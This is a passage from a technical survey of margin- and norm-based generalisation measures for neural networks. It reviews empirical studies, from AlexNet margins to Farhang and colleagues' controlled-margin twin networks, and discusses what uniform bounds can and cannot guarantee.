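Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, show in a linear model that either norm can be the better one. Each input matrix combines a signal shared by its class with a shortcut, a random rank-one matrix unique to that example. A classifier can use the shortcuts to memorise wrong training labels, but they don't help it classify new inputs. One simulation used 100 training examples, each with its label flipped with probability 0.45. When all the shortcuts shared one singular direction, spectral descent classified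 new inputs almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the shortcuts pointed in many directions, gradient descent was substantially better.

The difference arises because spectral descent scales all singular directions of the gradient to the same size. Shortcuts that share one direction get no more weight than a single direction of the signal. If 100 shortcuts have 100 different directions, each gets as much weight as the signal, and in the exactly orthogonal case the signal disappears from the limiting direction.

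Several classifiers can share the largest spectral margin, so the margin alone does not determine which one spectral descent finds. Braun and colleagues therefore had to follow the training dynamics to identify it. They also prove that a single step of spectral descent can fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still generalise well. Continued training then converges to a classifier with the largest possible spectral margin but a much higher test error.

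## Measurements on trained networks

The theorems about implicit bias describe the limit of infinitely long training, and most of the bounds are too large to certify an error rate. We can only find out by measuring whether the normalised margin of an ordinary trained network correlates with its test error. The studies below train networks in the usual ways, compute margins and norms from the final weights, and compare them with the generalisation gap.

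### The margins of AlexNet

Bartlett and colleagues tried their spectral bound on AlexNet. They removed all of its regularisation and trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The step size was 0.01 on every data set. For each training example they then computed

n × margin / (S ‖X‖_F)

Replacing the example's margin with γ gives the reciprocal of the bound's main term, without its logarithms. A network whose distribution of these values lies to the right of another's therefore has a smaller bound.

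Unlike the raw margins, these normalised margins clearly separated true from random CIFAR-10 labels, and were smaller for the random labels. They were much larger for MNIST, an easy task, than for CIFAR-10. With random labels on both datasets, MNIST's were slightly smaller than CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error on it was high.

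Bartlett and colleagues also followed AlexNet during training. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off. Dividing this product by the margin removed the growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. Weight decay did not visibly shift the distribution at any of the strengths they tried. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that weight decay barely changes test accuracy.

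The order of the tasks matches their difficulty. But the study covers only a handful of tasks and one architecture, and many quantities that grow when labels are harder to fit would give a similar order. The study does not test whether the normalised margin predicts which of two networks trained on the same data is better.

For *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018), Liao, Miranda and colleagues produced networks with the same architecture and training error but different test errors, either by changing the scale of the initial weights or by first training on partly random labels. They then divided each layer by its Frobenius norm and recomputed the loss. In a homogeneous network this divides every output by the product of the norms, Π_F, so the new loss depends on the margins relative to Π_F. The training and test losses of the rescaled networks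 were related almost linearly, and networks with a lower rescaled loss generally had a lower test error. Both ways of varying the networks are drastic, and networks that differ only by ordinary changes in training may be harder to rank.

Larger margins can also go with worse test error. Leo Breiman showed this in 1999 for boosting, which combines many weak classifiers. One boosting algorithm gave larger margins than the standard one but had a higher test error. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, found the same with spectrally normalised margins in convolutional networks. When the network was not too expressive for its data, training and test margins changed similarly, and the training margins could predict the trend in test error. In over-expressive networks, the training margins improved uniformly while the network overfitted.

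### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared 40 measures on a much larger scale. They used three values each of batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, which gave 3^7 = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until its loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss could not explain the results. Repeated runs and a second data set of house numbers, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They took γ to be the 10th percentile of the training margins.

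Each measure's score is Kendall's τ, which is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. A good complexity measure should therefore have a τ near 1.

A single hyperparameter with a strong effect can dominate τ. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on network depth would reach τ = 0.362. They therefore also compute τ among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, and average the results over the settings of the other hyperparameters and then over all seven hyperparameters. This average, Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

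The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for four measures. Sharpness, in the last row, is how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error, where each change is proportional to the size of the weight.

| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimiser | Weight decay | Width | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms over margin | −0.31 | −0.78 | −0.70 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.57 | −0.46 |
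| Product of Frobenius norms over margin | 0.51 | −0.29 | 0.58 | −0.91 | 0.36 | 0.74 | −0.09 | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Frobenius over spectral norms | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.74 | −0.90 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Sharpness | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral measure's correlation with the generalisation gap has the wrong sign for every hyperparameter. Training recipes that generalised better, such as those with more dropout, tended to produce larger spectral norms. The full spectral complexity did no better, with τ = −0.54 for zero reference matrices and −0.58 with the initial weights as references.

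Both products do badly on depth, because the deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps but a product over more layers tends to be larger. At a fixed depth, the Frobenius product over the margin scores 0.30 on average across the other six hyperparameters, and the spectral one scores −0.38. Jiang and colleagues also tested a variant of the Frobenius product that ranks networks of the same depth in the same order as the original but adjusts for depth differently. Its depth score was 0.91 instead of −0.91, which raised Ψ from 0.12 to 0.38. Most of the Frobenius product's failure therefore comes from how it scales with depth.

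Dividing by the margin raised Ψ only slightly, from 0.117 to 0.130 for the Frobenius product and from −0.482 to −0.456 for the spectral product. The inverse margin alone had Ψ = 0.12 in the main results, but an appendix gives −0.12. Results on SVHN were similar. After division by the margin, Ψ was 0.11 for the Frobenius product and −0.40 for the spectral product.

These results don't directly contradict the AlexNet study, because a measure can respond to the difficulty of a task and still rank training recipes wrongly. Bartlett and colleagues changed the labels, while Jiang and colleagues kept the labels and changed the training recipe.

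Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that an average such as Ψ hides failures. They judge each measure by its worst case, because a satisfactory theory should hold across the whole range of settings it claims to cover. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. For over 1.6 million pairs of networks, they checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which network had the larger generalisation gap.

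By this standard, no measure did better than random guessing, and each always mispredicted the effect of at least one hyperparameter change. This worst-case test is severe, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a starting point. When they varied one hyperparameter at a time, most measures robustly predicted the effect of training set size, and norm-based measures best predicted the effect of the learning rate. All measures were less reliable at predicting the effects of width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures succeeded in a large fraction of cases.

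### Bounds that grow with the training set

The good results for training set size are surprising because Nagarajan and Kolter had reported the opposite in a second 2019 paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained fully connected networks on growing subsets of MNIST and stopped when 99% of the training points had a margin of at least 10. As n grew, test error fell, but the weights moved further from their starting point and the norms grew so fast that the spectral bounds rose despite the division by √n.

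The two findings need not conflict. A norm divided by √n falls as n increases only if the norm grows more slowly than √n, and its growth rate can vary with the optimiser, the batch size and the stopping rule. We therefore cannot count on a norm-based bound to shrink with more data.

To test whether a better uniform bound could repair this, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a task in which every two-sided uniform bound fails. A two-sided bound limits the difference between test and training error in both directions. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector with ‖u‖² = 1/n. The second is noise z, with D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier that starts at zero and takes one gradient step to raise its margins has weights w = Σ y_i x_i. The first part of w is 2nu and the second is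 Σ y_i z_i.

On a new input, the first part contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to the margin, and the noise contributes a random number with variance of about 1,024n/D. If D = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies roughly 4 in 100,000 new inputs. The vector w contains a copy of each training input's noise, which adds about 32 to the margin on that input and brings it to about 36.

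Replacing every z_i by −z_i and keeping the labels changes the margins to 4 − 32 = −28, so the same classifier gets every example in the mirrored training set wrong. But the mirrored set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for typical training sets and for all classifiers that training produces from them. It therefore has to cover this classifier on the mirrored set, where the training error is 1 and the test error is almost 0, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the class is limited to the classifiers that gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter observed a similar failure in a wide two-layer ReLU network that learned to tell two concentric spheres apart.

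In this task, w has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.66, so the main term of the linear margin bound, 2ΛR/(γ√n), is 2 × 6√n × 5.66/(36√n), or about 1.9 for any n. If the first part of w is dropped, the remaining classifier has no information about the signal and guesses on new inputs. Its training margins are still about 32 and its length is about 5.66√n, so its normalised margin is about 5.66/√n. This is only 6% below the 6/√n of the original classifier, which is nearly perfect.

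In one reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) bounds the error of a learned classifier through a surrogate, a related classifier that generalises uniformly. In the example, the surrogate can be the first part of w alone, which is the same for every training set. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the surrogate's training and test error, so it remains to show that the noise part rarely changes the decision on a new input. Uniform bounds are therefore still usable, but only if we know which part of the classifier to discard.

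*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of margin bound for this linear task and for a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function. If the signal is strong enough, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has almost no test error, but a classifier with half the maximum margin may fail completely. The paper also shows that classical margin bounds and one-sided uniform bounds fail on these tasks. Generalisation here depends on how close the margin is to its maximum for the data, which cannot be determined from the ratio γ/‖w‖ alone.

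### Equal test error, different norms

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked at how much the measures change when test error does not. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their main example is the path norm. To compute it, they squared every weight, fed the network an input of all ones, added up the outputs, divided by n and took the square root. They also divided the result by the 10th-percentile margin.

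Stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which averages past gradients) and a learning rate of 0.01 gave a path norm of about 10⁵ on the smallest training sets. The path norm fell steadily as the training set size n grew, and the path norm divided by the margin was about ten times lower. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and had no consistent trend. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude as n grew. Test error barely differed between the three optimiser settings.

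Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels in a two-class version of FashionMNIST and found that changing the learning rate could reverse the path norm's trend with label noise. With Adam, a tenfold change reversed it. With momentum, the path norm fell with label noise at a learning rate of 0.001 and rose at 0.1.

Spectral and Frobenius measures were similarly unstable:

- **Frobenius distance from the initial weights:** for DenseNet-121, another deep image classifier, this distance (divided by √n) fell steadily with n under momentum but was U-shaped under Adam.
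- **Spectral distance:** for ResNet-50 it declined steadily under momentum, but under Adam it fell and then rose.
- **After the network fits the data:** Adam kept increasing the parameter norm and the Frobenius distance, whereas momentum left them flat.
- **Inverse margin:** it evolved in nearly the same way under both optimisers during training, though it too had bumps in some plots against n.

To quantify this, they took pairs of networks with the same architecture and data set whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, and computed the median factor by which a measure differed within a pair. The runs combined seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table shows their logarithmic scores converted into factors. The first column is the median over six combinations of data set and architecture, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

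| Measure | Median of six | Network-in-Network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius over spectral norms | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Inverse margin | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms over margin | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Product of Frobenius norms over margin | 10²⁰ | 27 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | 2 × 10²⁸ | 36 | 2 × 10²³ |

The enormous factors come from multiplying over many layers. A factor of 2.25 per layer becomes about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 50 layers. Network-in-Network is much shallower, and its products differ only by factors of 27 and 36. Most of the spread comes from differences in hyperparameters, since runs that differed only in random seed agreed much better.

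The drift also has a structural cause. Networks such as ResNet-50 contain normalisation layers, which bring each unit's input to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by c > 1 therefore leaves the output and the margin unchanged but increases the product of norms. Dividing the margin by this product cancels the scale of the weights in a plain ReLU network, but here it makes the result depend on that scale.

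Zhang and Louis ran a controlled experiment in which the weights grow while the function stays the same. Multiplying the weights of a scale-invariant network by c divides the gradient by c, so the step size must be multiplied by c² to produce the same change in direction. They prove that, for such networks, a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay computes the same function at every step as a run whose learning rate grows exponentially, with suitably adjusted weight decay. With momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 0.0005, the weights in the second run can be about 150 times as long as in the first after 10,000 steps. Over four layers, the product of norms would then be about 500 million times larger for the same classifier. In their test on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly changed.

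Some measures are stable but uninformative. One of the best-regarded PAC-Bayes measures, which depends on the weight norm and the tolerated noise, had almost the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, though test errors differed widely. The number of parameters is also stable but does not explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis contrast all these measures with a bound that uses only the probability that random weights fit the training labels. This bound tracked the difficulty of the data, but it cannot capture any effect of the optimiser.

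They consider the objection that a good measure ought to depend on the optimiser, since different optimisers find different functions. They reply that a measure should change when test error changes and not otherwise. That seems a fair requirement for a measure meant to explain test error. Failing it is less damaging to a bound, which only has to be an upper limit and may be loose by different amounts for different training recipes.

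### Corrupted and perturbed images

In the benchmark *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the design of Jiang and colleagues on test images that differ from the training images. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, images with corruptions such as noise, and sequences of gradually perturbed images. The table gives Ψ, averaged over the architectures, for the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on each kind of test image.

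| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse margin | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Sum of log Frobenius norms | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Parameter norm over margin | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Nakai and colleagues call the second measure a path norm, but for these networks they compute it as the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, so it ranks networks exactly as the product of Frobenius norms does. Its score of 0.14 on the clean images is close to the 0.12 that Jiang and colleagues found for that product, and it disappears on the altered images. The score for the product of spectral norms again has the wrong sign throughout.

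The raw inverse margin does better on altered images than on clean ones, partly because of how the benchmark defines the gap. If the gap is instead the drop from clean test accuracy to accuracy on altered images, the scores of 0.19 and 0.23 fall to 0.10 and 0.16. The ratio in the fourth row is not a normalised margin, because it changes when the weights of a network with several layers are rescaled. The benchmark therefore does not show how a margin divided by the matching product of norms would do on altered images.

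### Correlation and cause

In all these studies, the chosen hyperparameters affect both the measure and the test error. More dropout, for example, tends to raise the weight norms and reduce the generalisation gap. This could produce a correlation between norm and gap even if the norm had no influence on the gap.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two cases with a conditional independence test. They fix the values of up to two hyperparameters and compute how much information the measure still carries about which network has the larger gap. The score is the lowest value over all such choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of spectral norms over the margin scored 0.048, nearly as much as the best sharpness measure at 0.054. The inverse margin scored 0.005. The spectral product is therefore informative, but in the opposite direction from the bound, and much of its information disappears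 once the depth is known. The test also leaves at least five hyperparameters free, since fixing all seven would leave no networks to compare, and any of the free ones could still influence both the measure and the gap.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show that a bound can be valid without identifying a cause of the error. Their bound for a linear classifier grows with ‖w‖, but rescaling w after training leaves the classifier's error unchanged. The data and the algorithm determine the norm, which is informative about the error only as long as nobody changes it directly. Rescaling does not affect a normalised margin, but other interventions may break the margin's link with test error.

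The natural next step is to add the measure to the training loss and check whether test error changes. Jiang and colleagues warn that this test can mislead in two ways. First, the extra term may make the loss harder to minimise, in which case a poor result would not be evidence against the measure. Second, the optimiser may already favour a large margin, so an explicit term would add little even if margins do matter.

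## Experiments that set the normalised margin directly

The two warnings by Jiang and colleagues concern penalties added to the training loss. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) instead choose a normalised margin in advance and train the network until it reaches that value. They use this control to ask whether the normalised margin always affects test error, and whether it ever does.

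### A recipe for choosing the margin

Their recipe controls the inputs, the outputs and the weights:

1. Before training, rescale every input to length √d_0. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its vector gets length 28.
2. Train with the squared loss Σ (f(x_i) − α y_i)², where α is the target margin. For two classes, y_i is +1 or −1. For more classes, y_i is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
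3. After every optimisation step, multiply each weight matrix W_l by √d_l/‖W_l‖_F, which returns its Frobenius norm to √d_l.

If training brings the loss to zero, every training point has a margin of α. The scaled Frobenius margin is this margin divided by the product of the ratios ‖W_l‖_F/√d_l. The third step keeps every ratio at 1, so the scaled Frobenius margin is also α. The cross-entropy loss would not fix the margin at a chosen value, because it keeps falling as the margins grow.

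Farhang and colleagues use an optimiser called Nero, which constrains the weights slightly more than the recipe requires. It makes the weights coming into each unit sum to zero and have Euclidean norm 1, so a layer with d_l units has Frobenius norm √d_l.

The recipe controls spectral norms only weakly. A layer's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm and at least the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the layer's smaller dimension. For a network with five weight matrices, 784 inputs, hidden layers of width 5,000 and ten outputs, these limits allow the product of the spectral norms to be as small as about 2.5 or as large as about 80 million.

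### Reversing the order of the margins

In the first experiments, Farhang and colleagues trained one network of this size on 1,000 MNIST images with their true labels and another on 1,000 images with random labels. They then compared the distributions of spectrally normalised margins, which are the margins divided by the spectral complexity S, calculated using the initial weights as reference matrices.

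They first ran the experiment with ordinary gradient descent and no weight control, stopping at about 95% training accuracy. In a second run they used Nero, trained to perfect training accuracy and raised the target margin for the random labels.

| Weights | Labels | Target margin | Test accuracy | Larger spectrally normalised margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | True | 1 | 81% | Yes |
| Free | Random | 10 | 8.3% | No |
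| Controlled | True | 1 | 81% | No |
| Controlled | Random | 100 | 10% | Yes |

(For the first row, a figure caption gives 81% and the appendix gives 88%.)

The first run reproduces what Bartlett and colleagues saw with AlexNet. The network trained on random labels has raw margins about ten times as large as the network trained on true labels, but after dividing by S, the true-label network has the larger margins. In the second run, the random-label network's raw margins are about 100 times as large. Its spectral complexity is evidently less than 100 times as large, so its normalised margins are still larger, even though it learned nothing about digits.

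The two runs differ in the optimiser, the stopping point and the target, so comparing them does not show which change reversed the order. Farhang and colleagues also picked the target of 100 to produce the reversal. This doesn't matter for a counterexample, because one trained network with large normalised margins and chance-level accuracy shows that large normalised margins do not guarantee low test error.

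### Twins with matching margins

The next experiments compare pairs of networks with the same architecture and nearly the same scaled Frobenius margins. In the first, both networks have two layers and a width of 2,048, and fit the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images at the same target margin. One also fits an attack set of 1,000 further images, with random labels, at that target margin.

The two margin distributions nearly overlap on the 500 shared images. The ordinary twin classifies 81% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the attacked twin 35%. About a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so roughly 600 of the 1,500 labels that the attacked twin learned were correct. That is 40%, close to its test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues report that they could move the margins of such twins more or less as they chose by changing the target, whether or not the networks generalised.

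The two networks in the second kind of pair differ only in how the experimenters found their weights. For the first network, they drew random Gaussian weights and rescaled them to the required norms, repeating this until the network classified five training images correctly. They then trained the second network with Nero until its outputs on the five images matched those of the first almost exactly. The largest relative mismatch was about 0.006% on MNIST and 0.03% on CIFAR-10.

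The training set has to be tiny for this to work. If a random network labelled images like a fair coin, it would get all five images right about once in 32 attempts, but all 20 right only about once in a million.

Farhang and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of sampled and trained networks at each of eight widths, using seven-layer networks on three pairs of MNIST digits and convolutional networks on dogs and ships from CIFAR-10. At some widths, average test accuracy clearly differed between the sampled and trained networks. Their margins on the training images agree, so the difference must come from something else that the search method influences. This is weaker evidence than the attack set, because the gap does not appear at every width and five images give little information about either class.

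### What a uniform bound must allow

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is consistent with Farhang and colleagues' counterexamples, although Farhang and colleagues describe them as going against the theory. The theorem sets an upper limit on test error, and a high enough limit can hold for both the network with a small error and the one with a large error. The experiments contradict the stronger claim that, of two networks, the one with the larger normalised margin generalises better. They also show how high the limit has to be to hold for both networks.

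Suppose we could prove that, with high probability over the draw of n training points, every network of a given architecture whose scaled Frobenius margin is at least γ on every point has a test error of at most g(n, γ). Such a uniform bound would cover every network that meets the margin condition, however it was found, including one trained with the help of other data.

The attacked twin has the target margin on all 500 correctly labelled images and a test error of 65%. The attack doesn't depend on an unusual choice of the 500 images, so g(500, γ) must be at least about 0.65 at that margin. The ordinary twin has the same margin and belongs to the same class, so the theorem can't guarantee it an error below about 65%, although its actual error is 19%. Better constants or a different proof cannot close this gap, because within the class the bound depends only on the number of images and the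 margin.

The random-label network gives a similar result. It reached its target of 100 under weight control, so its scaled Frobenius margin is about 100. If the labels of new images are random too, no classifier can get more than about 10% of them right, so g(1,000, 100) must be at least about 0.9. A sensible margin bound does not increase with the margin, so g(1,000, 1) must also be at least about 0.9, yet the true-label network, whose target was 1, has an error of only 19%.

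The conclusion is the same for spectrally normalised margins. The random-label network has larger margins than the network with true labels, so its bound is smaller. That bound must still be at least 0.9, so the bound for the network with true labels must be greater than 0.9.

The argument from random labels relies on the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues holding for any distribution of inputs and labels. A theorem could avoid this argument by assuming that the labels depend on the images in some orderly way. That assumption would not help against the attacked twin, because its 500 shared images and its test images all have true labels.

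The hand-built network described earlier, which memorises random inputs at a scaled margin of 350, already ruled out a bound proportional to 1/(γ√n). The experiments show that an ordinary gradient-based optimiser finds similar networks on real images.

One way to avoid this problem would be a theorem that covers only the networks that standard training on the n points produces. This would exclude the attacked twin, which was trained on 1,000 additional images. However, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear task with mirrored training sets, which shows that uniform bounds can fail even for a class restricted in this way.

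A bound could also use more information about the network. The attacked twin may well differ from the ordinary one in its spectral norms, its distance from the initial weights or its sensitivity to the input, which the experiment did not match. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on how much this can help, which applies to any estimate of test error that uses only the trained network and its training set, including estimates based on sharpness or on any norm.

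Here is a simplified version of their argument. Let a class of networks be able to label d points in every possible way, let every input be one of these points with equal probability, and let the training set have n ≤ d/2 examples. The training set reveals at most n labels. A given trained network that fits them could have come about in two ways:

- The true labels are exactly the network's own outputs, so its test error is zero.
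- The true labels agree with the network on the training points but are unrelated to it elsewhere, so it is wrong on about half of the remaining points. Its test error is then about (d − n)/(2d) or more, which is at least 1/4.

An estimate that depends only on the network and the training set gives the same number in both cases, so it is off by at least 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that any such estimate fails for nearly half of all combinations of training algorithm and labelling. They also prove that if an algorithm learns some part of a rich enough class well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for every labelling, even if the estimate uses a full description of the algorithm.

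This theorem is about accuracy across all labellings, most of which have nothing to do with the content of the images. A bound can still be accurate for natural labels and standard training if its proof uses assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly, and they acknowledge that scholars disagree about which published bounds their result affects.

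A third option is to use the margin relative to the largest margin that the data allow, as *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* does. The twins do not test this idea, because their shared target margin may be far below the largest margin the architecture could reach on the 500 images.

### Varying the margin in ordinary training

To answer their second question, Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images with true labels and tested them on the full test set. They had no attack set and no random labels. An earlier study had shown that increasing the scale of the initial weights can take a network from good test accuracy down to chance, and they suspected that the normalised margin was behind this. They ran three experiments:

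- **Initialisation scale:** they varied the scale of the initial weights, kept the target margin at 1 and left the weights free during training.
- **Target margin:** they varied the target, kept the initialisation scale fixed and again left the weights free.
- **Scaled Frobenius margin:** they used the full recipe, with the weight norms fixed, and varied the target.

Larger initial weights lowered the test accuracy, and larger targets raised it. When all the test accuracies were plotted against the target margin divided by the product of the final Frobenius norms, the three curves nearly coincided. So in these experiments the normalised margin determined the test accuracy, and networks with larger normalised margins generalised better.

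Part of this agreement follows from homogeneity. In a two-layer network without biases, gradient descent with a target of 1 from weights multiplied by c follows the same path as gradient descent with a target of 1/c² from the original weights, except that all weights are c times as large and the effective step size differs by a factor of c². The two runs end with the same classifier and normalised margin. If the initialisation scale multiplies every layer by the same factor and the steps are small, the first two curves must therefore coincide, whatever causes good generalisation.

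The third curve is more informative because the recipe projects the weights after each training step, which changes the course of training. But all three experiments vary the same ratio of target size to weight size, which also affects how much the network's internal features change during training. A wide network with large weights can reach a small target after tiny relative changes to its weights, and then behave much like the kernel classifiers described earlier, whose features stay fixed. Farhang and colleagues mention this possible connection. Their experiments show that changing the normalised margin in this way changes test accuracy, but they do not separate the effect of the margin from that of the features.

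The curves coincide for networks trained on true labels by a standard procedure. The attacked twin shows that other influences can change the accuracy by 46 percentage points at a fixed normalised margin. Farhang and colleagues explain the trend with a Gaussian process model and test its prediction about averages of many networks.

### Later experiments

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, did a similar experiment, but to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise much later. They trained three-layer ReLU networks of width 200 on 1,000 MNIST images with a squared loss, and after each step they rescaled all the weights together to a fixed total norm.

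When the norm was too small, the networks could not fit the training data. Near the standard initial norm, both training and test error were low. At larger norms the training error stayed low, but the test error rose. The targets were the same throughout, so a larger norm means a smaller normalised margin. Ignoring biases, doubling the weights of a three-layer network divides the normalised margin by 8. The rise in test error at larger norms therefore agrees with the trend that Farhang and colleagues found, in a deeper network and with a constraint on the total norm instead of each layer's.

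Liu and colleagues also let the norm fall during training. Networks that started from large weights quickly fit the training images, but their test accuracy improved much later, as weight decay reduced the norm. In a small artificial task, the time to reach good test accuracy was inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it.

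They found similar patterns for film reviews and molecular properties, but only with small training sets. With more MNIST images, test error was low over a wider range of norms. With the full set of film reviews, training and test error rose and fell together. The normalised margin may therefore matter less when data are plentiful. All the experiments by Farhang and colleagues use 1,500 training images or fewer.

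An earlier method, minnorm training, also intervenes on the norm by searching for small weights that still fit every training example. On MNIST, *Minnorm training* (2018) reports much smaller weight norms than ordinary training and better validation accuracy than either plain stochastic gradient descent or weight decay. The comparison with weight decay is confounded because those runs fit the training data less well.

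Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, extended the comparison of sampled and trained networks. They found that, on small training sets, networks sampled at random until they fit the data reach test accuracy comparable to networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. They argued that good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, not the optimiser.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated this with 2,000 small convolutional networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the initial weights that Chiang et al. used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random sampling 82.8%. With smaller, standard initial weights, gradient descent's average rose to 96.3%. The sampled networks did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change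 the network's decisions.

Peleg and Hein used the cross-entropy loss, which is already close to zero when large weights produce large outputs of the right sign. The gradient then vanishes, and training stops with small normalised margins. Their explanation fits the initialisation experiment of Farhang and colleagues. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from sampled networks that already fit the data, using the standard scale, test accuracy improved in almost all cases.

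Peleg and Hein also looked at networks trained for only one pass through the data, which had normalised losses similar to those of the sampled networks. Within the same range of normalised loss, the trained networks still had better test accuracy. This supports the conclusion from the sampled twins that the search method matters beyond the margin, although they compared groups of networks, not exactly matched pairs.

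The choice of normaliser affects some of these comparisons. Chiang et al. divided outputs by the product of Frobenius norms and found that wider sampled networks were more accurate at a fixed normalised loss. Peleg and Hein found the opposite when they divided by an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient with respect to the input over the training and test images.

They therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy, which needs no normaliser. As width increased, the trained networks became more accurate and their margins grew, while the accuracy of the sampled networks hardly changed. For both kinds of network, greater depth reduced the margins and never improved accuracy on these small training sets. The twin networks of Farhang and colleagues avoid the problem because both networks in a pair have the same architecture.

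None of these studies repeats the full procedure on a large modern network. Farhang and colleagues mostly used fully connected networks with two to seven layers, and their main positive result comes from two-layer networks trained with a squared loss. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which sets no target for the margin, and many contain normalisation layers. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, changing the optimiser changed the path norm of ResNet-50 by several orders of magnitude, with or without division by the margin, while the test error barely changed. Plotting accuracy against a margin divided by weight norms may therefore not give a single curve for such networks. The counterexamples are less sensitive to scale, since a uniform bound meant to cover all networks must also cover small ones.

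Sampled networks also raise the question of why a random choice among all networks that fit the data should generalise. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies networks whose weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded range, subject to fitting the training labels. It proves that if a small network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function, a sampled network of width W and depth D has error at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithms and factors for the input and output dimensions.

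The sampled network has about W²D weights, so this is a large improvement when wd is much smaller than W. A great many settings of the large network's weights compute almost the same function as a small network, and they take up far more volume than the settings that fit the training data but generalise badly. The bound does not depend on the margin, and it holds with high probability over the sampling rather than for every network that fits the data. Networks like the attacked twin are therefore consistent with the bound, as long as random sampling rarely produces them.

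Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with m labels corrupted by an adversary, where the error bound is of order W(wD + m)d/n. With about 900 wrong labels among 1,500 and a width of 2,048, as for the attacked twin, the bound exceeds 1,000, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network sampled to fit those labels. If the share of wrong labels stays fixed as n grows, the bound stays proportional to that share times W, so it is useful only when the share is well below 1/W.

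## A Gaussian process model of the normalised margin

Farhang and colleagues tried to explain why larger normalised margins went with better test accuracy in standard training by studying how a typical network behaves, rather than worst cases such as the attacked twin. A typical network here is one drawn at random from all those with the required outputs on the training points. Its behaviour can be calculated exactly for very wide networks, because random wide networks behave like a Gaussian process. Bernstein (2023) gives the fullest derivation in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*.

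### Random functions

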